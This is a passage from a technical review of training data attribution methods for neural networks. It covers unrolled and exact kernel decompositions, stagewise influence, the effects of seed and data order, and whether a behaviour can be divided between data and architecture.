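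Doing this directly requires the weights from every step, which is far too much to store for a large model. SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the distributions of the gradients and the curvature stay the same within each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that SOURCE treats the gradients and curvature as independent. Bae and colleagues needed only six checkpoints in their experiments.

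The assumption makes the long product easy to sum. Take one direction in parameter space with curvature $h$, and suppose an example contributes the same gradient $g$ at each of $K$ steps. Its total effect on the weights in that direction has size

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta h)^K}{h}\, g.$$

With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the sum is almost exactly $g$ for a curvature of 1, which matches the influence function's $g/h$. For a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the influence function gives $10{,}000g$, but the sum is only about $10g$ because the run is too short for the weights to move that far. A limited run acts much like damping, except that the length of the run sets the amount. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in stages.

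#### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the gradient through training exactly. Its algorithm works backward from the last step, calculating how the example weights affected the output through each step and adding up these contributions. It saves a few intermediate states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others, so the run must be repeatable, with the same initial weights and the same order of examples.

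When a random 1% of the training data was removed and the model retrained, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation with the true losses of 0.96 for a small image network and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B during fine-tuning. The best earlier method reached 0.25 on the image network, and earlier methods did no better than chance on Gemma. Some of this gap arises because MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have gone, and the retraining keeps that run's random choices fixed, while methods such as TRAK try to predict an average over runs.

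MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because even an exact gradient gives only a linear prediction. MAGIC also requires a separate backward calculation for each output, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues aim to reduce this compute by recovering the gradients for many outputs at once.

The training also has to be smooth, meaning a small change in the example weights changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the calculation a few hundred steps into the run often fixes this, but then the scores leave out everything the model learned before that point.

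#### Data-value embeddings

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, compute everything in the unrolled formula except $\nabla f$ and store the result for each training example. They call it the example's data-value embedding. Scoring a new output then takes one dot product per example. If $g_s$ is the gradient of an example used at step $s$, its embedding is approximately

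$$e_s = \eta_s g_s - \eta_s \sum_{t > s} \sum_{z \in B_t} (g_{t,z} \cdot g_s)\, e_{t,z},$$

where $g_{t,z}$ and $e_{t,z}$ are the gradient and embedding of a later example $z$. The calculation starts at the last step and works backward. If many later texts have similar gradients, they reduce the example's score. An early text about quantum computing keeps most of its influence if few later texts cover the subject, and loses it if many do.

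The method has to record a compressed gradient for every example at the step that used it. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text corpus, this took about 170 gigabytes. In that run, the texts' scores were very high for a short time at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the high early scores to very large gradients, and the low middle scores to similar texts that came later and reduced the influence of the earlier ones.

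They checked this by selecting training batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only during about the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit. These results are useful support because the selection did not use the embeddings.

### Where the errors build up

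Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate such scores are for single examples. They removed one example from one step, reran the rest of training and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change.

The first large source of error was the optimizer. Most unrolled formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares and uses them to scale each parameter's step. Removing an example changes these averages, and so also changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect. The table gives rank correlations with the true changes:

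| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. Each step adds a small error, which grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate over the run. The scores were nearly perfect for examples from the last few steps and much worse for early ones. The scores in *MathaMAGICal*, described in the first section, were also accurate over 100 steps and poor over a full run.

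This makes it harder to measure what the start of training contributed. The high early scores that Wang and colleagues found belong to the examples followed by the most training steps, and they also used the plain formula to approximate Adam, an optimizer closely related to AdamW. The batch-selection experiment is therefore better evidence for their early phase than the scores are.

Deng and colleagues recommend predicting only a few steps ahead when choosing training data. On MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Their largest model had about a billion parameters, and their analysis doesn't cover MAGIC.

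### Stages of learning

The unrolled methods estimate a training example's effect on the finished model. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead study how an example's influence changes during training. They need a measure that works at any checkpoint, including those where the loss has flat directions and the Hessian can't be inverted.

They use the Bayesian influence function, which considers a whole distribution of weights. Weights with a lower total training loss are more probable. If training example $i$ gets a little more weight, the distribution shifts toward weights that fit it better, and the average of any quantity $\phi$ changes at the rate

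$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(\theta)]}{\partial w_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L_i(\theta), \phi(\theta)\big).$$

If $\phi$ is the loss on another example and the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the covariance is positive, so training more on one example helps with the other. Researchers estimate the covariance without a Hessian by taking noisy training steps around a checkpoint, with a term that keeps the weights close to it, and recording the losses. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) introduced this version for single checkpoints and found it about as accurate as the best classical estimates. With a unique minimum and plenty of data, the method approaches the classical formula.

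Lee and colleagues predicted that influence would peak when a network changes suddenly from one way of solving a task to another. During the change, the distribution covers both solutions. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the new one, and let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the differences in average loss on examples $i$ and $j$ between the two solutions. The covariance then includes an extra term, $\pi(1-\pi)\, d_i d_j$, which is largest when $\pi$ is one half and disappears when the change is complete. The covariance within a solution can also differ between the two, so an example's influence may change sign.

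#### Dogs and sparrows

They tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns which features belong to which living things. Such a network is known to learn the broadest distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" improved its predictions for "sparrow", since both are animals. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made those predictions worse. The influence peaked when the network's internal representations of mammals and birds split apart. Retraining without "dog" and tracking the loss on "sparrow" throughout gave a similar influence curve.

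Another check removed examples only during short windows of training. The loss changed most when the window coincided with the predicted peak. This tests timing more directly than ordinary retraining, which removes the examples from every stage.

#### Language models

Lee and colleagues measured influence between types of token in Pythia models. One type was tokens that repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. Predicting these is called induction. Their influence on one another began to grow at about step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. This timing roughly matches earlier work on when the circuit for induction forms. Opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other very early in training, but soon had the opposite effect as the model learned to tell them apart.

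These curves show only that the timing matches. Better evidence comes from a small language model trained from scratch. Giving induction examples more weight sped up the circuit's formation much more when done just as the circuit began to form than when done earlier.

If an example's influence changes sign during training, a score that sums over the whole run can be near zero even though the example mattered a great deal at two stages. The sum may still correctly predict the effect of leaving the example out. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between the theory, which describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and the optimizers people use.

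### The same data, different models

Even with the data fixed, training involves chance, because a random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) measured leave-one-out effects over repeated training runs on small sets of images and tested whether each effect differed from zero. On 150 MNIST images, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the examples varied and 0.331 when the initial weights varied. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692. For most single images, therefore, the tests could not distinguish the effect from chance, though a few images had a consistent effect.

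Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that attribution should predict the distribution of outputs over many training runs. An example can then be influential by changing the average output, the spread of the outputs or the whole shape of the distribution. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another hardly moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A score based on averages would have missed the second point. On MNIST, they used the same approach to choose images whose removal should make the results less variable, and retraining confirmed that it did.

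On this view, noise also explains part of the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, because detecting the effect of removing one example requires retraining many models.

#### When influence functions and unrolling agree

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the two main families of methods. As training continues, the change in the weights that unrolled differentiation predicts approaches

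$$H^{+} \nabla L(z, \theta) + v,$$

where $H^{+}$ inverts the Hessian only in directions that have curvature, and $v$ lies entirely in the flat directions. The first term is the influence function. The loss does not have to be convex, but there are other conditions:

- The step size shrinks toward zero, though slowly enough for training to reach a minimum.
- The weights settle at a local minimum, and they do so quickly enough. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, the predicted change would grow without limit.
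- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.

Under these conditions, training keeps correcting the weights in every direction that has curvature, so the details of the run stop mattering there. Training doesn't correct the weights in the flat directions, so $v$ can depend on the whole history of the run. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the flat directions barely affected the output, and the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. A language model that sees each text once and stops before it converges is much further from meeting these conditions.

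#### Reshuffling the data

Attribution scores can also change considerably with the order of the training data. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping the positions of two images of the digit 1. One image had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected quite different sets of influential examples across several shuffles.

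A changed score can still be correct. In the example with 10, 2 and 10, the two copies had different effects. But the change is a problem for someone who wants to clean a data set before the next training run, because the order will be different again.

Averaging the scores over runs doesn't fully solve this. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but someone who will train once may prefer to remove the first, and someone who will train many models and keep the best may prefer to remove the second.

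Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with the example from models trained without it. They argue that when training consists of many similar steps, this can be summarized by a single number $\mu$, the distance between two bell curves of width 1 that are as hard to tell apart as the two sets of models. Their method, f-INE, estimates $\mu$ from gradient similarities at the steps of one run, and its selections were much more consistent across shuffles. However, all the steps of a run share the same initial weights, so one run may provide little information about how results would vary with other initial weights.

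### Different histories behind similar behavior

Networks can also reach similar accuracy while their internal workings still depend on training order. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits, in the same order.

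Mutlu compared the networks' activations in two layers, using a score that is 0 if they represent a set of test images in the same way. In sixteen pairs, both networks were above 97% accuracy and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, the pairs' average difference score was 0.139, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on about 3% of images.

More shared training did not remove the difference. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000, by which point the average gap in accuracy was 0.18 points. The increase may be due to chance. The difference also appeared when both early stages contained all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated.

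The different representations contained much the same information. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on them with 500 labeled images per digit, the results were nearly the same. With 50 images per digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first did about 0.6 points better.

Replacing ReLUs with a version that always lets some gradient through reduced the difference between paired networks after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The difference fell in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause. The networks were also tiny, and none of the controls measured how much two networks differ when only the shuffling within each stage changes. Some of the difference may therefore come from small early disagreements that training amplified, rather than from the order of the tasks. The training data alone cannot explain the difference, because both networks in a pair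 had trained on the same images the same number of times.

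## Dividing a behaviour between data, architecture and training history

Suppose a model predicts 0.25 for an example whose target is 1, and takes one gradient step on it. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. How far the prediction moves depends on the formula the model uses and on its weights before the step:

| Model | Weights before the step | Change in the prediction |
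|---|---|---|
| $f = w$ | $w = 0.25$ | 0.075 |
| $f = uv$ | $u = v = 0.5$ | 0.039 |
| $f = uv$ | $u = 1$, $v = 0.25$ | 0.081 |

Every row has the same example, loss and starting prediction. Both formulas can produce any number, so the models could eventually learn the same predictions, but their predictions respond differently to changes in the weights. In $f = uv$, the slope with respect to each weight is the value of the other, so to first order the prediction moves by $0.075\,(u^2 + v^2)$. The sum $u^2 + v^2$ is 0.5 when both weights are 0.5, and about 1.06 when they are 1 and 0.25.

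The two versions of $f = uv$ share an architecture, so they differ because of their training histories, which include the initial weights. The training example's contribution is therefore defined only for a given architecture and history. Real networks show the same dependence. In *Training, learning and inference*, Wang (2026) applied the same weight updates to small language models in different states of training and measured different effects on their outputs.

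One can still write a trained network's output as an exact sum of contributions from training examples, but it is harder to establish whether such a sum shows what caused the output.

### Path kernels

The factor $u^2 + v^2$ is a simple case of the tangent kernel,

$$K_\theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'; \theta),$$

which measures how strongly a small step on the input $x'$ moves the prediction for $x$. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up these effects over a whole training run. If the steps are infinitely small, the result is

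$$f(x; \theta_T) = f(x; \theta_0) - \int_0^T \sum_n L'_n(t)\, K_{\theta(t)}(x, x_n)\, dt,$$

where $L'_n$ is the derivative of the loss on training example $n$ with respect to the model's prediction for it. The trained network's output is its initial output plus one contribution from each training example.

Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, which memorize the training data and predict by comparing new inputs with it. A true kernel machine has the form $b + \sum_n a_n K(x, x_n)$, with coefficients $a_n$ that are the same for every input $x$. Domingos's coefficients change with $x$, because each is an average of the loss derivative weighted by the kernel, which depends on $x$. Courtois, Morel and Arias (*Can neural networks extrapolate?*, 2022) find this dependence hard to interpret. They prefer the weaker claim that the network's rate of change at each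 moment of training is a kernel machine. In their experiments, the kernel helped explain predictions on simple, low-dimensional tasks but was less useful for a network that had to learn which parts of a shape are connected.

Real training takes steps of finite size $\eta_k$, which adds an error of order $\sum_k \eta_k^2$ to the formula. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that this error is significant at ordinary step sizes, and showed how to remove it. For each step, they take each training example's gradient at the old weights, as the step itself did, and average the gradient for the new input $x$ along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

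For $f = uv$ with weights $u = 1$ and $v = 0.25$, the step raises $u$ by 0.01875 and $v$ by 0.075. Along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, the average slope of $f$ is 0.2875 for $u$ and 1.0094 for $v$. Multiplying each slope by its weight's change gives 0.0054 for $u$ and 0.0757 for $v$, which add up to the true change in $f$ of 0.0811. This is integrated gradients applied to weights instead of inputs, with the untrained network as the baseline.

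The exact formula of Bell and colleagues is generally a sum of kernel machines, one per training step. It reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant throughout training. For classifiers, they keep the derivatives constant by treating the log-probabilities as the network's output, because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's log-probability is always −1. But a confident classifier still learns little from an example it already gets right. The factor that shrinks that example's gradient has moved into the kernel, so the constant coefficients don't measure how much the network learned from each example.

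A single kernel machine also needs an initial output that is the same for every input. Bell and colleagues arrange this by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training.

### Adding up examples, parameters and steps

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extended the exact formula to AdamW and split it further, so that it covers individual parameters as well as training examples and steps. They begin by dividing each update into parts:

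$$\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s = -\sum_k d_s(k) - r_s.$$

Here $d_s(k)$ is the part of step $s$ that comes from training example $k$, and $r_s$ is the part that comes from weight decay, which shrinks the weights whatever the data. AdamW averages gradients over many steps, so an example can contribute to steps after the one that used it:

$$d_s(k) = \sum_{j \le s,\; k \in B_j} \alpha_{s,j}\, \frac{\nabla L_k(\theta_j)}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}} + \epsilon}.$$

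The sum covers every step $j$ whose batch $B_j$ contained the example. $L_k$ is the example's weighted loss, and $\alpha_{s,j}$ combines the learning rate with the weight step $j$ still has in the running average. The denominator contains $\hat v$, AdamW's running average of squared gradients, and a small constant $\epsilon$.

If $\bar g_s(x)$ is the gradient of the output for $x$, averaged along the line from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$, then after $N$ steps

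$$f(x; \theta_N) = f(x; \theta_0) - \sum_{s,k,i} \bar g_{s,i}(x)\, d_{s,i}(k) - \sum_{s,i} \bar g_{s,i}(x)\, r_{s,i},$$

where $i$ runs over the parameters. In words, the final output is the untrained network's output, plus one term for every combination of step, training example and parameter, plus the terms for weight decay. Adding up the terms for a layer, a batch or a stretch of training gives that group's score.

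The theorem is exact, but a computer has to approximate the averages $\bar g_s$ with a limited number of points on each line. Eichin and colleagues checked how often the sum reproduced the network's classifications:

| Network and task | 10 points per step | 100 points per step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.8% | 100% |
| Transformer, addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

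They also used the parameter scores to prune the MNIST network. When they removed 70 to 99% of the parameters, leaving the output layer intact, accuracy was similar to that of an established pruning method that retrains the network as it prunes. The scores therefore predict, to some extent, the effect of removing parameters.

#### Grokking

The main case study concerns grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and then begins to generalize much later and rather suddenly. The transformer trained on addition modulo 113 had learned its 4,000 training sums almost perfectly by step 800, when its accuracy on new sums was still near zero. That accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939.

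The scores suggest three phases. The output layer mattered most during memorization. The attention and middle layers then gained influence as the network began to form a general method. In the last phase, most layers lost influence, and weight decay mattered more than the training examples. The input and output layers also adjusted to what the middle layers had learned.

To test this account, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first middle layer of the finished network into a new one and initialized the rest at random. The new network generalized within 200 steps and skipped the memorization phase. Copying the attention layer alone was enough to get this result. The experiment is more convincing than the scores because the researchers changed the starting weights and observed the effect. It also shows how much history can matter, since the same architecture and task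 led to a very different course of learning.

#### EuroLLM

For a language model, the full set of terms is far too large to store. Eichin and colleagues used 37 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters. They assembled one batch with the same mixture of 35 languages to replace the original batches, took a single training step on it from each checkpoint, and divided the resulting change in loss on other text among the layers. The average change was about $-6 \times 10^{-4}$, and the scores reproduced it with an error of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$.

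Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the MLP layers. After that, the attention layers gained influence. The arithmetic is extremely accurate, but it describes 37 simulated steps, not the run that produced the model. The two phases are useful for describing which parts of the model were ready to learn at each checkpoint, but testing whether either phase was necessary would require intervening on the layers.

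#### What the scores do not predict

Eichin and colleagues write that the ExPLAIND framework "is not designed to provide causal explanations", but they tested its data scores against retraining, using the linear datamodeling score. On pictures of cats and dogs, ExPLAIND scored 0.06, and TracIn and TRAK both scored 0.05, so all three barely predicted the effects of retraining. On MNIST, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn. TRAK beat both except when only one example was left out, where ExPLAIND did best.

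Their explanation is that retraining tests measure an average over runs, whereas their scores describe one run. This is probably part of the reason, but the exact sum would also fail to predict the result of repeating that same run without an example. A comparison with a method that does estimate such effects shows this.

### Skipping a stage of training

Developers usually train language models in stages, such as pretraining on web text followed by fine-tuning. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how the final model would have behaved if it had skipped one of them. A stage $S$ is any set of training steps. In the counterfactual run, the weights stay as they are during the steps in $S$ and change as usual during all the others. If $\gamma(x, \theta)$ measures performance on $x$, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, the effect of the stage is

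$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta_K) - \gamma(x, \theta_K^{-S}),$$

where $\theta_K$ are the actual final weights and $\theta_K^{-S}$ are the final weights of the run without the stage.

To estimate this without retraining, they take the change that a step $t$ made to the weights, carry it forward through every later step, and multiply the result by the gradient of the performance measure. With plain gradient descent and weight decay $\lambda$, this gives

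$$\hat\tau_t = \nabla \gamma(x, \theta_K)^\top \left[ \prod_{k=t+1}^{K-1} \big( I - \eta_k (H_k + \lambda I) \big) \right] (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

It is the unrolled formula from the previous section, applied to a whole update instead of one example's gradient. With momentum, the calculation also has to track the change in the velocity, the running sum of past gradients. Each later step then multiplies the changes in weights and velocity by

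$$M_k = \begin{pmatrix} I - \eta_k (H_k + \lambda I) & -\eta_k \mu I \\ H_k + \lambda I & \mu I \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\mu$ is the momentum factor. A stage's score is the sum of the scores of its steps.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks in three stages on different data, retrained them with each stage left out, and compared the results with the estimates. The table gives the correlations across test examples. The number after each slash is for data-value embeddings, which they adapted to whole stages:

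| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated by 0, 45 and 90 degrees | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.93 |
| Photographs of faces | 0.55 / 0.44 | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.42 |
| Online comments | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.70 |

These are good results, especially for the comments, where the model was a version of Google's Gemma 3. They show that the method can identify which test examples a stage helped more than others. But correlation ignores the overall size of the effects, so the results don't show that the method can identify which of two stages mattered more.

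The method also helped to locate an unwanted shortcut in a network that learned to recognize blond hair, where gender was a misleading clue. Zhang and colleagues divided the training into ten stages and scored each by how much it helped the network predict gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-probability of the correct gender by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

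#### Where the estimate fails

Adding up the effects of single steps can misstate the effect of a whole stage, even in a very simple model. In the example from the previous section, a prediction starts at 0, trains on 10, 2 and 10, and moves through 5 and 3.5 to 6.75. Suppose the first two steps form a stage. Without them, the prediction would go straight from 0 to 5, so the stage raised the final prediction by 1.75. The effects of skipping each step alone are 1.25 and −0.75, which sum to only 0.5. The 1.25 assumes that the model still takes the second step, which halves the first step's effect. For consecutive steps, it would be better to carry the stage's total change of 3.5 through the remaining step, which halves it to 1.75 and so matches the stage's actual effect.

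Zhang and colleagues also derive a general limit on the error. For a stage that begins $m$ steps before the end of training, the error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, C D^2 \exp(2 m \eta \Lambda).$$

$D$ is the total size of the changes the stage's steps made, and $\eta$ is the largest learning rate. $\Lambda$ measures how quickly training can magnify small differences, and $C$ combines limits on the derivatives of the loss and of the performance measure. If $\eta\Lambda$ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that began 1,000 steps before the end and about 22,000 for one that began 5,000 steps before it.

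The bound describes a worst case, and the real error can be much smaller. The estimates for faces improved from stage to stage, as expected from the bound, but those for X-rays were worst for the last stage. Even so, the bound does not guarantee a small error for pretraining, which comes first, lasts longest and changes the weights most.

A training stage also combines data with optimizer settings, so its score could reflect the settings rather than the data. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value partway through training on MNIST, the later steps got lower scores even though the kind of data had not changed.

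### Why an exact sum is not a causal division

In the run on 10, 2 and 10, the terms of the exact sum are the changes at the three steps, and they add up to the final prediction, $5 - 1.5 + 3.25 = 6.75$. The effects of skipping each step add up to only $1.25 - 0.75 + 3.25 = 3.75$. The terms of the exact sum add up to the output because each one keeps the other steps as they were. If the model had skipped the first step, the second would have started from a different prediction and raised it instead of lowering it. The effects of skipping steps include such changes in later steps, so they don't add up to the output. In general, a score can't both include these changes and add up to the output.

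AdamW adds a further complication. Suppose the first batch contains two examples whose gradients for some parameter are 3 and 1. On its first step, AdamW divides the total gradient by its absolute value, so apart from weight decay the parameter moves by the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. ExPLAIND's formula attributes three quarters of this movement to the first example and one quarter to the second. But if either example were missing, the remaining gradient would still be positive and the parameter would move just as far. The formula divides the step's numerator between the examples but treats the denominator as fixed, even though it also depends on them.

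#### The missing architecture term

The exact sum has terms for examples, parameters, steps and weight decay, but none for the architecture. Every gradient in the sum depends on the architecture, much as the factor $u^2 + v^2$ does in the one-step example. The architecture can't be a separate term because it determines the size of all the terms.

The initial output $f(x; \theta_0)$ depends on both the architecture and the particular starting weights, so it can't be treated as the architecture's share of a behaviour, even though untrained networks already shape saliency maps. If the last layer's weights start at zero, the initial output is the same for every input, but the architecture still determines how the network learns.

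An architecture's effect can be defined only relative to another architecture. A training example can have a weight of zero, but an architecture has no obvious equivalent, because a model without one produces no output. In the one-step example, replacing $f = w$ with $f = uv$ reduces the movement by 0.036 if $u$ and $v$ are equal and increases it by 0.006 if they are 1 and 0.25, so even the sign of the effect depends on the training history.

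#### When both are necessary

Suppose a language model can use a name that appeared 5,000 words earlier. Learning to do this requires training texts in which such distant names matter and an architecture whose context extends that far. We score the ability 1 if the model has both and 0 otherwise. Removing the texts lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does replacing the architecture with one limited to 1,000 words of context. The two effects add up to 2, although the score to be explained is only 1.

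When a behaviour requires both the data and the architecture, the Shapley value gives each 1/2, because whichever is added second produces the behaviour and each is second in half of the orderings. This equal split reflects a convention of treating the two alike, and it depends on how the causes are counted. If training must also run long enough, and that counts as a separate cause, each of the three gets 1/3, even though the model has not changed.

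Biologists have long faced this problem with genes and environment. *Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease*, a paper on multiple sclerosis, compares it to the area of a rectangle, which is not due mainly to either its length or its width. The comparison fits $f = uv$ exactly, because the area is the length multiplied by the width.

Causes that each have an effect alone can also interact. In an example from *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022), the background risk of lung cancer is 1 in 1,000. One exposure alone adds 9 cases per 1,000 people and another alone adds 4, so their separate effects predict a risk of 14 in 1,000 for people with both. The actual risk is 35 in 1,000. The additional 21 cases arise from the combination, and the effects of each exposure alone don't determine how to divide those cases between the two.

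Some joint effects can be divided between their causes. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, starts with a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Physics has a separate law for each force, so one can calculate the two forces and compare their sizes, which works because the forces add. Dividing a network's behaviour between data and architecture in this way would require separate laws for what training data do without a network and what a network learns without data, and nobody has such laws.

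#### Do causes come in degrees?

Philosophers disagree about whether one cause of a particular event can be more of a cause than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that it can't, partly because the proposed measures give such different answers. In one of their cases, lightning starts a forest fire while a careless smoker is nearby. If the measure is how necessary each cause was, oxygen counts for more than lightning, because there would have been no fire without oxygen, whereas the smoker might have started one without the lightning. If the measure is how nearly sufficient each cause was, lightning counts for more, because forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. Baron and colleagues think that people who need a quantity should use one that clearly exists, such as how much pollution each person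 caused when several people dump toxic liquid in a lake.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) defend degrees of causation. They cite a large psychological literature to argue that people think of causes in this way, and add that degrees help scientists decide which causes to investigate first.

Both positions are compatible with most uses of attribution. A developer can rank training stages by the effect of skipping them and inspect the top one first, without believing that the ranking measures how much each stage caused the behaviour. But a claim that a behaviour is "70% due to the data" has no meaning until whoever makes it names the measure and the alternative that the data is being compared with.

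### Comparing architectures and seeds

Experiments can still answer narrower questions. If researchers train two architectures on the same data and only one acquires a behavior, then the choice of architecture made a difference under those conditions. This comparison is hard to control. The two networks may have different numbers of parameters, in which case they can't start from the same weights, and they may need different learning rates. Researchers can tune the rate for each network to compare the architectures at their best, or use one rate for both to compare them under the same settings, and the two methods may give different results.

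Varying the random seed while keeping the data and architecture fixed shows how much a behaviour depends on the initial weights and the order of examples. If the behaviour appears in only some runs, the seed made a difference. If it appears in every run, the seed probably matters little within the range tested. The data alone may still not have produced the behaviour, because all the runs also shared an architecture, an optimizer and its settings.

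A larger experiment could train every combination of several architectures, data sets and seeds, and calculate how much of the variation each factor explains. But the percentages would depend on which architectures and data sets the researchers included. Suppose a model's score is the product $a \times d$, where $a$ is a number for the architecture and $d$ a number for the data:

| Architectures tested | Data sets tested | Variance explained by architecture | By data | By interaction |
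|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 13% | 83% | 3% |

The same rule produces the scores in both experiments. Architecture seems to matter more in one of them only because the architectures there differ more than the data sets do.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the biologist Richard Lewontin's objection that this share depends on which genotypes and environments a population contains, so it describes that population and doesn't show how genes and environment produce the trait in one person. In the same way, a study of fifty networks can show that data sets explain most of the differences between them, but it can't show what share of one network's behaviour came from its data.

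Crossed experiments are most informative when researchers report the result for each combination. In the two-cause example above, a table of all four combinations would show that the ability appears only when both the texts and the longer view are present. This fully describes how the two causes combine, and assigning each cause a percentage would obscure it.

### Learners that change their own data

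In the cases so far, the data were fixed before training, which made it at least possible to change the architecture or one training step without changing the data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so its data depend on its architecture and training history. An early update affects which examples the model sees later.

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes two ways to ask what one update contributed. Replay removes the update but trains the model on the same later data. Intervention removes it and lets the changed model collect new data. With a fixed data set, the two give the same answer.

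Suppose an early update raises the chance that a model tries a useful strategy in the next round from 50% to 80%. With the update, the final score is 1 if the model tries the strategy and 0 if it doesn't. The update also has a harmful side effect, so either score would be 0.1 higher without it. Replay keeps the next round as it happened, so the update appears to lower the score by 0.1. Intervention lets the next round change, so the expected score is 0.8 with the update and $0.5 \times 1.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.6$ without it, which means the update raised the expected score by 0.2.

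Rege proves that such a reversal of sign can happen even in a two-round bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. For a small change in an update's weight, the two answers are related by

$$I_{\text{intervention}} = \mathbb{E}[I_{\text{replay}}] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\, F(c).$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible sequences of later data, $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the weight, and $F(c)$ is the final performance after $c$. Replay leaves out the sum. TracIn and ExPLAIND also leave it out, because both work from the data the model actually saw.

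The omission matters less when learning is slow. In Rege's bandit, the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner never becomes almost certain to choose one option. This result covers a fixed number of rounds, so it may not carry over to a long training run in which many small changes accumulate.

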